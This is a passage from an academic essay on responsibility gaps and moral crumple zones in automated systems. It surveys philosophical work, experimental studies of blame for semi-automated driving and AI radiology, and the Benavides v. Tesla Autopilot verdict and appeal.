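Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) distinguishes several forms of responsibility. Even if nobody deserves resentment for a harm, someone may still have to explain it or make changes to prevent a recurrence. Whether this closes the gap depends on which form of responsibility was missing. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate repeats an older dispute about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. For someone who thinks responsibility is about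 when resentment is fitting, a manager's explanation does not close the gap.

Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks those who argue that responsibility gaps exist to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. Da Silva, in *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), also treats the existence of gaps and their moral status as separate questions.

### What a gap would cost

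One worry is that people take less care when they expect to escape blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this argument about everyone who designs, regulates or operates AI. In experiments, holding overseers accountable had mixed effects. The worry is probably more serious for the people who set staffing levels, because they can choose to change those levels, whereas an overseer can't choose to stay alert for eight hours.

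John Danaher described a different problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). After a serious harm, people want to punish somebody. As machines cause more harms, this desire will arise more often, and fewer people will deserve the punishment. Danaher feared that the public would then look for scapegoats, and Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, cite him for the further claim that vigilantism could result. Tigard's forms of responsibility don't remove this problem, because a person who wants punishment may not be satisfied with an explanation.

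Blame is also only part of what can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which need different remedies.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody involved could have predicted or prevented a crash |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own reasons to others | A doctor can't tell a patient why the software led her to a diagnosis |
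| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | An agency relies on a contractor's software that outsiders can't examine |
| Active responsibility | People who know, accept and can carry out their duty to prevent harm | A manager thinks only about a product's technical benefits |

Punishing an overseer may close the culpability gap but leave the other responsibility gaps open. The active responsibility gap seems the most important for inattention because it exists before anyone is hurt. An employer already has this gap if it has never told its overseers how quickly attention fades or given them a way to ask for relief.

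In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argued that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, such as which of two patients gets the last bed in intensive care, every option sacrifices something important, and whoever decides has to live with it. Letting a machine decide could spare people that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result. This argument gives no reason to tolerate gaps caused by inattention, because noticing a pedestrian doesn't require sacrificing one important value for another.

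### Designing for control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems for meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. In the version they use, which Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions must meet two conditions, but nobody has to steer the machine or watch it constantly.

The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Because Uber's software delayed braking, it tracked the company's wish to avoid needless braking better than the more important reason, that a person was in the road. An attentive operator could have compensated for the delay, but Uber hadn't made sure it could count on one.

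The tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use knows enough about what the system can and can't do. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold her to account for what it does, and be able to fulfil that role. This is different from tracing a lapse to an earlier choice. The drowsy operator might know the car's weaknesses perfectly and still fail the condition, because she can't stay alert for as long as the role requires. To meet it, her employer would have to shorten the shifts, add a colleague, or find a safe way for the car to handle hazards by itself. Just putting someone in the seat isn't enough. Faas and colleagues similarly recommend that designers give overseers the knowledge and causal influence that moral responsibility requires.

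This is useful advice before a system goes into service. It is less helpful for assigning blame after a failure, since it shows that control was missing but not who should have supplied it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads can be culpable, but ordinary ideas about knowingly taking risks would support the same verdict. Herman Veluwenkamp also points out that some reasons, such as the reason not to run people over, apply to everybody. If a car responds to that reason, we can't tell from its behaviour who controls it, and therefore who is responsible.

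### Taking responsibility for what one did not control

Perhaps someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Maximilian Kiener rejected that in 2022 and defended a weaker idea, that people can make themselves answerable, meaning others may demand an explanation from them. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that the people and organisations involved in medical AI take on some moral responsibility for its errors, even where they aren't strictly blameworthy.

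The weaker idea is more plausible. By making a promise, a person can acquire duties to explain, apologise or pay. But a promise doesn't make her able to notice a hazard, so it doesn't make her deserve blame for missing one she couldn't have noticed. Employers may also ask overseers to be the ones who volunteer. An operator who must sign a statement accepting responsibility before she can start work has not accepted it very freely, and signing doesn't help her stay attentive. The proposal makes more sense for executives, who benefit from the system and can change how it operates.

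In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of answerability for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They argue that if someone approves each action, the agent loses the independence that made it useful, while checking overall patterns afterwards is too late to prevent some harms. They propose doing much of the oversight before the agent starts. The person who delegates the work, called the principal, writes down the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should respect, and when it must stop and ask. The principal later inspects what the agent did and revises these instructions.

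In the main example, the head of a research group uses an agent to manage her correspondence. The agent has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that is already full. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would never have approved of this pattern, but no single refusal revealed it.

Baum and colleagues hold that the overseer is answerable for the pattern even if her instructions were reasonable and she could not have foreseen it. They call this strict moral answerability. David Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable for a harm unless she had an opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Following Kiener, Baum and colleagues reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. She owes the students an answer, but doesn't yet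 deserve blame. She is open to blame if she can't show either that the pattern was justified or that it was wrong but she had a good excuse. If the agent ignored adequate instructions, its provider is answerable too, and this doesn't reduce what she owes.

On this view, it hardly matters whether the principal was paying attention when the agent acted, since nobody expected her to watch every step. This is better than pretending she was watching. It also shows that the victim still has someone to question even if nobody is to blame, which the original argument overlooked.

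However, answerability doesn't always produce control. Baum and colleagues concede that written instructions and inspection records can create an illusion of control, and that their safeguards make this illusion easier to detect but don't prevent it. They also accept that luck plays a part. Two principals might write equally careful instructions, but only one might face a case that the instructions don't cover.

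A bigger problem is that somebody has to read the records. If the agent is reliable, most of them will show nothing wrong, and the reader will be much like an operator on a quiet road. She may put on a video, tire without noticing, or receive more records than she can read. Baum and colleagues treat careless inspection as a fault that can deserve blame, but they say the approach will fail if it demands too much of a person without support. They think the principal is obliged not to deploy a system yet if nobody can oversee it properly. For most overseers, the employer decides on deployment and so has that obligation. Baum and colleagues leave this case for later work because their account so far covers only a single human principal, not organisations.

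## Blame that falls on the nearest person

An employer can receive less blame for an accident than the overseer it hired, even when it deserves more. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that highly automated systems make this likely. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator can end up protecting the technology, by taking the moral and legal blame for a failure she had limited control over. The technology keeps its reputation for being faultless, and the designers and managers behind it attract little attention.

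Elish thinks a moral crumple zone can form by accident, because of how people build and regulate the system, whereas scapegoating usually involves someone who picks a victim. Her best example is US certification, which counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the autopilot does this and the pilots then lose the aircraft, only the pilots can have failed under those rules.

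A moral crumple zone also differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. In Elish's cases, several people may meet them, such as managers who ignored a known defect, but the public mostly blames the operator. The two problems can occur together, as in the scapegoating that Danaher feared.

### Two accidents and a rule for pilots

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's primary cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't replace it, because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier and no indicator in the control room showed this.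 The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, after which over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission that investigated described systemic problems, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. She objects that the coverage neglected the managers, who had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers of the control room, which misled the people in it.

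In the second case, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disengaged and left two junior pilots in control. They had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from the stall required lowering it. As the nose rose further, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing.

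Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. CNN's report focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned the known defect only in its second half.

Elish had earlier studied lawsuits over aircraft autopilots with Tim Hwang. In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), she recalled that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automation took over more of the flying. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. But the rule is weaker evidence than the two accidents, because regulators may have good reasons to give one person final authority over a flight, and a court that enforces the rule hasn't necessarily misunderstood who controlled what.

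The cases show that the pattern can occur and suggest how, but they can't show how common it is, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. She also describes an exception from the 1980s, when a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians, who couldn't have known about the malfunction unless patients reported pain. The public learned of the overdoses only after months of inquiries. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident, which is plausible, but three accidents are too few to test it.

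These histories also cannot show that automation caused the blame to fall on the nearest person, because newspapers may blame the nearest person after accidents without automation too. Testing this would require comparing identical mistakes with identical results, changing only whether the other party was a machine.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) compared the blame people assign to human and machine drivers. Participants read about hypothetical cars with two drivers, one who drove and one who monitored and could override the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and in every story a pedestrian died. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.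 For a machine driver, participants rated either the car or the company that made it, depending on the experiment and the group.

In some stories only one driver made a mistake, by overriding a safe course and steering into the pedestrian. Participants blamed that driver heavily, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. In the others, the primary driver stayed on course toward the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in, much as in Tempe. The averages below are from the first experiment, as reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper.

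| Who drove | Who monitored | Blame on the primary driver | Blame on the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Person | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Person | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

A machine received 11 to 15 points less blame when it shared the car with a person than when machines did both jobs. But a person received about as much blame alongside a machine as alongside another person. This supports only half of Elish's claim. Having a human in the car protected the machine from some blame, but most of that blame did not move to the human.

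The gap between human and machine appeared in all five experiments, but its size varied a great deal.

| Experiment | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame on the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions of a crash | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | The same, with different comparison cars | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
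| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The fifth experiment is the best guide to public opinion, and it found the smallest gap, 2.6 points. Its standard error gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3 points. The fourth experiment used the same kind of articles but found a gap of 10.7 points, so the difference probably has more to do with who took part than with what they read. The third experiment's result looks fragile, because the 2018 version, which had more participants and a slightly different statistical model, reported no significant gap for that experiment.

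Awad and Levine expect juries to be biased toward absolving manufacturers when both driver and car make mistakes, and they suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said much the same in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. But the representative sample gave the machine about 66 points out of 100, which is far from absolving it. A gap of 2.6 points is a weak argument for federal rules, though there may be good ones.

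### Larger gaps and reversals

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found a much larger gap. Each of their 250 participants read one of five versions of a crash. The car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and asked the driver to take over immediately, but the driver failed to do so. Some drivers had been paying full attention, while others had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, or thinking about dinner or a holiday.

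Participants assigned the driver about 65 points more responsibility than the vehicle and 56 more than its manufacturer. They recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but did not assign them measurably less responsibility. They also judged mind-wandering about as harshly as choosing to read the news, although many philosophers would treat the two very differently. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment can't rule out a difference of up to ten points.

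The gap may be so large because the car did what its designers intended. It detected a problem and handed over control, as the autopilot on Flight 447 did. Awad and Levine's participants, by contrast, read about a machine that had chosen the wrong course itself. People may not regard a handover as the machine's mistake, even when it comes too late for anyone to respond. That would closely fit Elish's point about certification. But Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility in a broad sense, so some participants may have meant only that taking over was the driver's job.

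Other researchers have found the reverse. A team led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University found that people blame the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver when a semi-automated car crashes, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared automated cars with ordinary ones in six otherwise identical accidents. Participants blamed the automated car more in five of them and the human driver much more in the sixth. A follow-up experiment linked this reversal to how easily a human driver could have foreseen the incident.

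Blame may also depend on whether one party supervises the other. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied people and machines that acted independently in driving, medicine and military decisions, with 628 participants across three studies. In the first two, participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, and the effect was no different for machines than for people. This matches the results for the single-mistake stories in Awad and Levine's experiments. People don't seem to excuse machines in general. They sometimes do when a human has also failed, though Liu's result suggests not always.

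### Radiologists who overrule a correct AI

An experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025 asked 1,334 US adults, as potential jurors, to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by the radiology software company AZmed, reports that 72.9 percent judged against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that only half sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the brain bleed.

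Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "normal" results that are actually abnormal. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that error rates also reduced the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI. This seems reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning may have exercised good judgement if nine out of ten of the AI's warnings are false alarms, and a juror can't tell that without knowing the error rate.

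A second experiment varied how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about an AI that correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal and a radiologist who found no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

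Of the jurors told about a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) of those told about two. The difference is 22 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature Health*, reports that jurors were almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from the counts is 41 percent.

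Participants were more forgiving of the radiologist who read the scan twice, even though that radiologist had two chances to notice the bleed and missed it both times. They may have taken the first, independent reading as a sign of care. Their leniency doesn't show that reading twice helps patients. In the experiment with heart sounds, doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice still abandoned correct answers when the AI was wrong. A hospital could therefore adopt a procedure that protects its radiologists in court without knowing whether it catches more bleeds.

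These studies support Elish's argument only indirectly. The radiologist could simply have accepted the AI's warning, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and the AI had not failed. In the second experiment, participants judged only whether the radiologist had met her duty of care, so their answers can't show whether they would rather have blamed the hospital or the software company. They also read a summary, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for both sides.

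### When blame moves to the machine or its maker

Blame shifts to the machine most clearly under full automation. In Awad and Levine's second experiment, when a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made a mistake, participants gave the machine 59.5 points if it was driving and 48.5 if it was monitoring. When a fully automated car made the same mistake with only a passenger inside, the machine received 75.6. The passenger, who had no part in the driving, still received 32.6, according to the 2018 version. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes research in which people put more of the blame for a work accident on a robot if they believed it was autonomous.

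Beckers and colleagues also cite several studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the occupant had no steering wheel, pedals or override button. Yet their own participants hardly adjusted their judgments for a driver who had the controls but was in no state to use them. People therefore seem to respond more to whether an operator formally has a way to intervene than to whether she could realistically have used it. The overseers in the drone experiment judged themselves in a similar way. If this holds outside experiments, a company can keep much of the blame on an operator by leaving her a steering wheel, even if she has no time to use it.

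There is less evidence about how corporate knowledge affects blame. In the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, participants who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings assigned it more responsibility and the driver less. But the experiment did not vary what the manufacturer had known, so these participants may have been inclined to blame it anyway. The historical cases suggest that it matters when the evidence comes out. Investigators had traced the Therac-25 overdoses to the software before most people heard of them. Managers at Three Mile Island and engineers at Airbus knew about defects before the accidents, but early reports gave this little space. A trial gives lawyers time to bring out such evidence, and in 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash even though the driver had been distracted.

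### Operators who were at fault

Some of the operators Elish describes made serious mistakes. She writes that the pilots of Flight 447 should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. She also discussed the Tempe operator before the NTSB finished its investigation, when it seemed more plausible that the operator had been looking at the car's touchscreen. If an operator had real control and misused it, calling them a moral crumple zone makes them sound more innocent than they were.

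News reports from China suggest that such operators are not rare. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares crashes of partly automated vehicles with other crashes from 2015 to August 2025.

| Contributing factor | Partly automated vehicles | Other motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted driving | 28.7% | 9.8% |
| Speeding | 24.0% | 13.1% |
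| Fatigued driving | 18.5% | 12.1% |

The figures on distraction and fatigue support both sides. The drivers failed to do their job, but psychologists expect such lapses when a person supervises a car that drives itself. Speeding is harder to explain as a lapse of attention. All the figures depend on which crashes journalists chose to cover and what they wrote about them. Reports gave a single contributing factor for about 80 percent of the crashes involving automation and 84 percent of the others, so simple explanations are not unique to automated vehicles.

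An operator's fault does not reduce anyone else's. The Air France pilot may deserve full blame for pulling the nose up, and Airbus may still deserve full blame for sensors it knew were prone to icing. This suggests a more defensible version of Elish's claim, that people usually blame the company too little rather than the operator too much. Awad and Levine's first experiment fits this version better than the original, since the person received about the same blame whether the other driver was a person or a machine, while the machine received less when the other driver was a person.

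Operators do sometimes get too much blame. Whether a particular operator did depends on what she could have done. The operators at Three Mile Island, who acted on false readings, had much less control than an operator who watches a video instead of the road.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that Elish's account also leaves out how workers continually correct automated systems before an accident, while the systems get the credit for being reliable. This matters when judging an operator, because an accident report describes the one failure she didn't prevent and may not mention the ones she did prevent.

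## Liability for accidents under supervised automation

A court can make someone pay for an accident without deciding who deserves the most blame, and it can divide the cost of one crash between a careless driver and the company that built the car. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the leading American example so far, a Florida jury in August 2025 held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash that happened while the driver of one of its cars was reaching for his phone.

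### Negligence, shared fault and defective products

Most lawsuits over accidents allege negligence. The plaintiff has to prove four things: the defendant owed her a duty of care, he breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, she suffered harm that the law compensates, and the breach caused that harm. A driver owes this duty to everyone on or near the road. If he looks at his phone, runs a stop sign and breaks a pedestrian's leg, all four are easy to prove.

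Courts compare a driver with a reasonable person, whatever the driver's own abilities. Someone unusually prone to daydreaming still breaches the duty of care by daydreaming at the wheel, even if they would be morally excused. If the negligent person was at work, their employer usually has to pay, whether or not its managers did anything wrong. A private motorist isn't driving for an employer, so an injured person who wants more than the motorist's insurance will cover has to seek it from the carmaker.

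When several parties contributed to an accident, US juries usually assign each a percentage of the fault, a system called comparative fault. In Florida, a defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages. An injured person's own percentage of the fault reduces what she can recover, and in most states she recovers nothing if the accident was mostly her fault.

Claims against manufacturers often rest on product liability, which is usually strict, meaning that the plaintiff has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable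 alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. Under a Florida statute, juries must judge the design by what engineers knew when the company made the product. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective, although a company need not warn about obvious dangers.

### Planning for drivers who look away

The argument for holding makers of supervised automation liable is that they have to design for foreseeable carelessness, and people who supervise a reliable machine predictably stop watching it. If a company could have reduced this danger at reasonable cost and chose not to, it should pay for at least part of the harm. The driver's inattention doesn't excuse the company, because the company should have planned for it.

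Carmakers reply that this would turn them into insurers. They argue that people can misuse almost any product, that some drivers were reckless before cars had automation, and that a feature that makes most drivers safer isn't defective just because a few rely on it too much.

A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 shows where the two sides disagree. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss L:

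B < P × L

The burden on a driver depends on the precaution. Leaving a dropped phone on the floor until the next stop takes almost no effort and could save a life, so a driver who reaches for it at speed is clearly negligent. But Mackworth's watchers couldn't stay attentive in a comparable task, so it makes little sense to treat watching an uneventful road for hours without a lapse as a precaution a driver could take. The driver can still take breaks, or stop using the system when she notices that she is no longer watching.

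The result for the maker depends on what sort of driver it has to plan for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one car in 1,000 will at some point meet a hazard it can't handle, which will kill someone unless the driver steps in, and that we value a death at $10 million. An attentive driver misses 1 percent of such hazards. A driver who looks away a fifth of the time, and misses every hazard that arises then, misses 20.8 percent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01). A camera that sounds an alarm when the driver looks away halves the time spent looking away.

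| Driver | Hazards missed | Expected loss per car |
|---|---|---|
| Always attentive | 1% | $100 |
| Looks away a fifth of the time, no camera | 20.8% | $2,080 |
| The same driver with a camera | 10.9% | $1,090 |

The camera saves $990 per car if the company has to plan for drivers who look away, and nothing if it may assume that drivers are always attentive. In the first case, the company is negligent if it leaves out a camera that costs less than $990, including the nuisance of false alarms. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the company may assume attentive drivers. A court can also find both the company and the driver negligent, because each could have taken precautions.

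### The crash on Card Sound Road

The facts of the case come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims could go to trial.

George McGee bought a 2019 Tesla Model S partly to help with a 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. Its Autopilot system steers within the lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, but the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. On April 25, 2019, he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator and going 62. About 66 seconds before he crashed, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

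McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended ahead at a T-intersection with a stop sign. He later agreed that he could have seen it clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking.

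If a driver ignored too many warnings, Autopilot locked him out for the rest of the trip, which the court record calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system.

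### Three alleged defects and a warning

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on roads it wasn't meant for, monitored drivers poorly, and did not brake for the Tahoe.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have limited where drivers could turn on Autopilot. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and other limited-access roads, and that drivers should not use it where pedestrians might be present, but the car let McGee turn it on anyway. Geofencing software can prevent this by using the car's location to block a feature on unsuitable roads, and the plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already used it in its Super Cruise system. Tesla replied that under the industry's guidance for this type of system, the driver decides when and where to use it.

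Tesla's system monitored the driver by checking whether his hands were on the wheel. This is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at the floor. By Tesla's own account, McGee was steering with one hand and feeling for the phone with the other. A camera aimed at his face could have detected that he was looking down.

Tesla could also have made better use of the monitoring it had. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, suggested disabling the steering feature for a week after three strikeouts. This seems to me an even stronger example for the Hand formula than the camera, because it required no new hardware. The main burden would have fallen on drivers who had repeatedly ignored warnings.

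The braking claim was weaker. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that no car in the world at the time would have braked for a vehicle parked off the road, and certainly not with the driver's foot on the accelerator, and said tests of the most advanced 2019 cars supported this. Even if Tesla is right, this doesn't answer the other two claims. Tesla also said the experts had not identified a 2019 car with all three features they wanted, but a jury could find Tesla's car defective for lacking one of them.

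Tesla also argued that none of the alleged defects caused the crash. Other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. Bloom held that the plaintiffs didn't have to rule out that possibility. Under Florida law, they had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, and an accident can have several such causes. The plaintiffs' theory is plausible, since reaching for the floor is more tempting in a car that keeps itself in the lane. But nobody can know what McGee would have done, and one of the experts admitted that it would be speculative to say.

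The dispute about warnings depended on how one described the danger. Tesla said everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking, but Bloom thought the relevant question was whether everybody knows it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he knew he was responsible for the car but thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

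A clearer warning might have corrected McGee's idea of what Autopilot could do. It is much less likely to have kept him attentive, so the psychological evidence supports the claim about monitoring better than the claim about warnings.

### The verdict and what Tesla owes

The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the compensatory damages at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla's share is:

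0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of $242.57 million. McGee's 67 percent of the compensatory damages would be $86.43 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers suggested at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data, and emphasised earlier crashes and the company's exaggerated claims about Autopilot. Tesla moved for a new trial, partly on the grounds that the judge had already found no bad faith in its handling of the data and that the other accidents were too different to be relevant.

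Florida limits punitive damages in most cases to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages. Tesla argues that she should have applied it only to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would allow up to $127.71 million. Electrek reports that Tesla also claims a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

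| Possible result on appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Florida limit applied to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages no higher than Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla also argued that the compensatory damages should be no more than $69 million, which would reduce its share to about $23 million. Angulo's award was $16 million more than his lawyers had requested.

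In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she found the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision, and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, supports the company. The groups argue that in 2019, ordinary consumers did not expect a car to restrict where they could use driver assistance or to watch them with a camera. They also say that Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving out Autopilot, so the verdict acts as an "innovation tax" on features that could save lives.

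This argument is stronger for some precautions than for others. If a maker could reduce its liability only by abandoning driver assistance, and driver assistance saves lives overall, the verdict could do harm. But Tesla could have kept Autopilot and made it harder to restart after a strikeout. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that liability encourages companies to build safer products. That effect depends here on whether companies can predict which safeguards a jury will expect.

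The Chamber also warns about hindsight. Driver-facing cameras are much more common now than in 2019, and a jury in 2025 could easily forget this. But in 2017 the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit supervised automation to suitable conditions and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla did not respond. These recommendations are better evidence of what Tesla should have known than NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot's weak controls, which the agency used to justify a recall only after the crash.

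Tesla's objections to the punitive damages seem stronger than its claim that McGee was the sole cause. Florida allows such damages against a manufacturer only for something like a reckless disregard for human life, which plaintiffs must prove by clear and convincing evidence. In 2025, a Florida appeals court in *Tesla v. Banner* rejected a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art and complied with industry standards. The Chamber calls the facts of the two cases nearly identical. On the size of the award, it cites a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the compensatory damages left after the reduction for fault.

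The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that Autopilot's defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, in a later article on the appeal). No ruling has been reported yet.

### Why earlier plaintiffs lost

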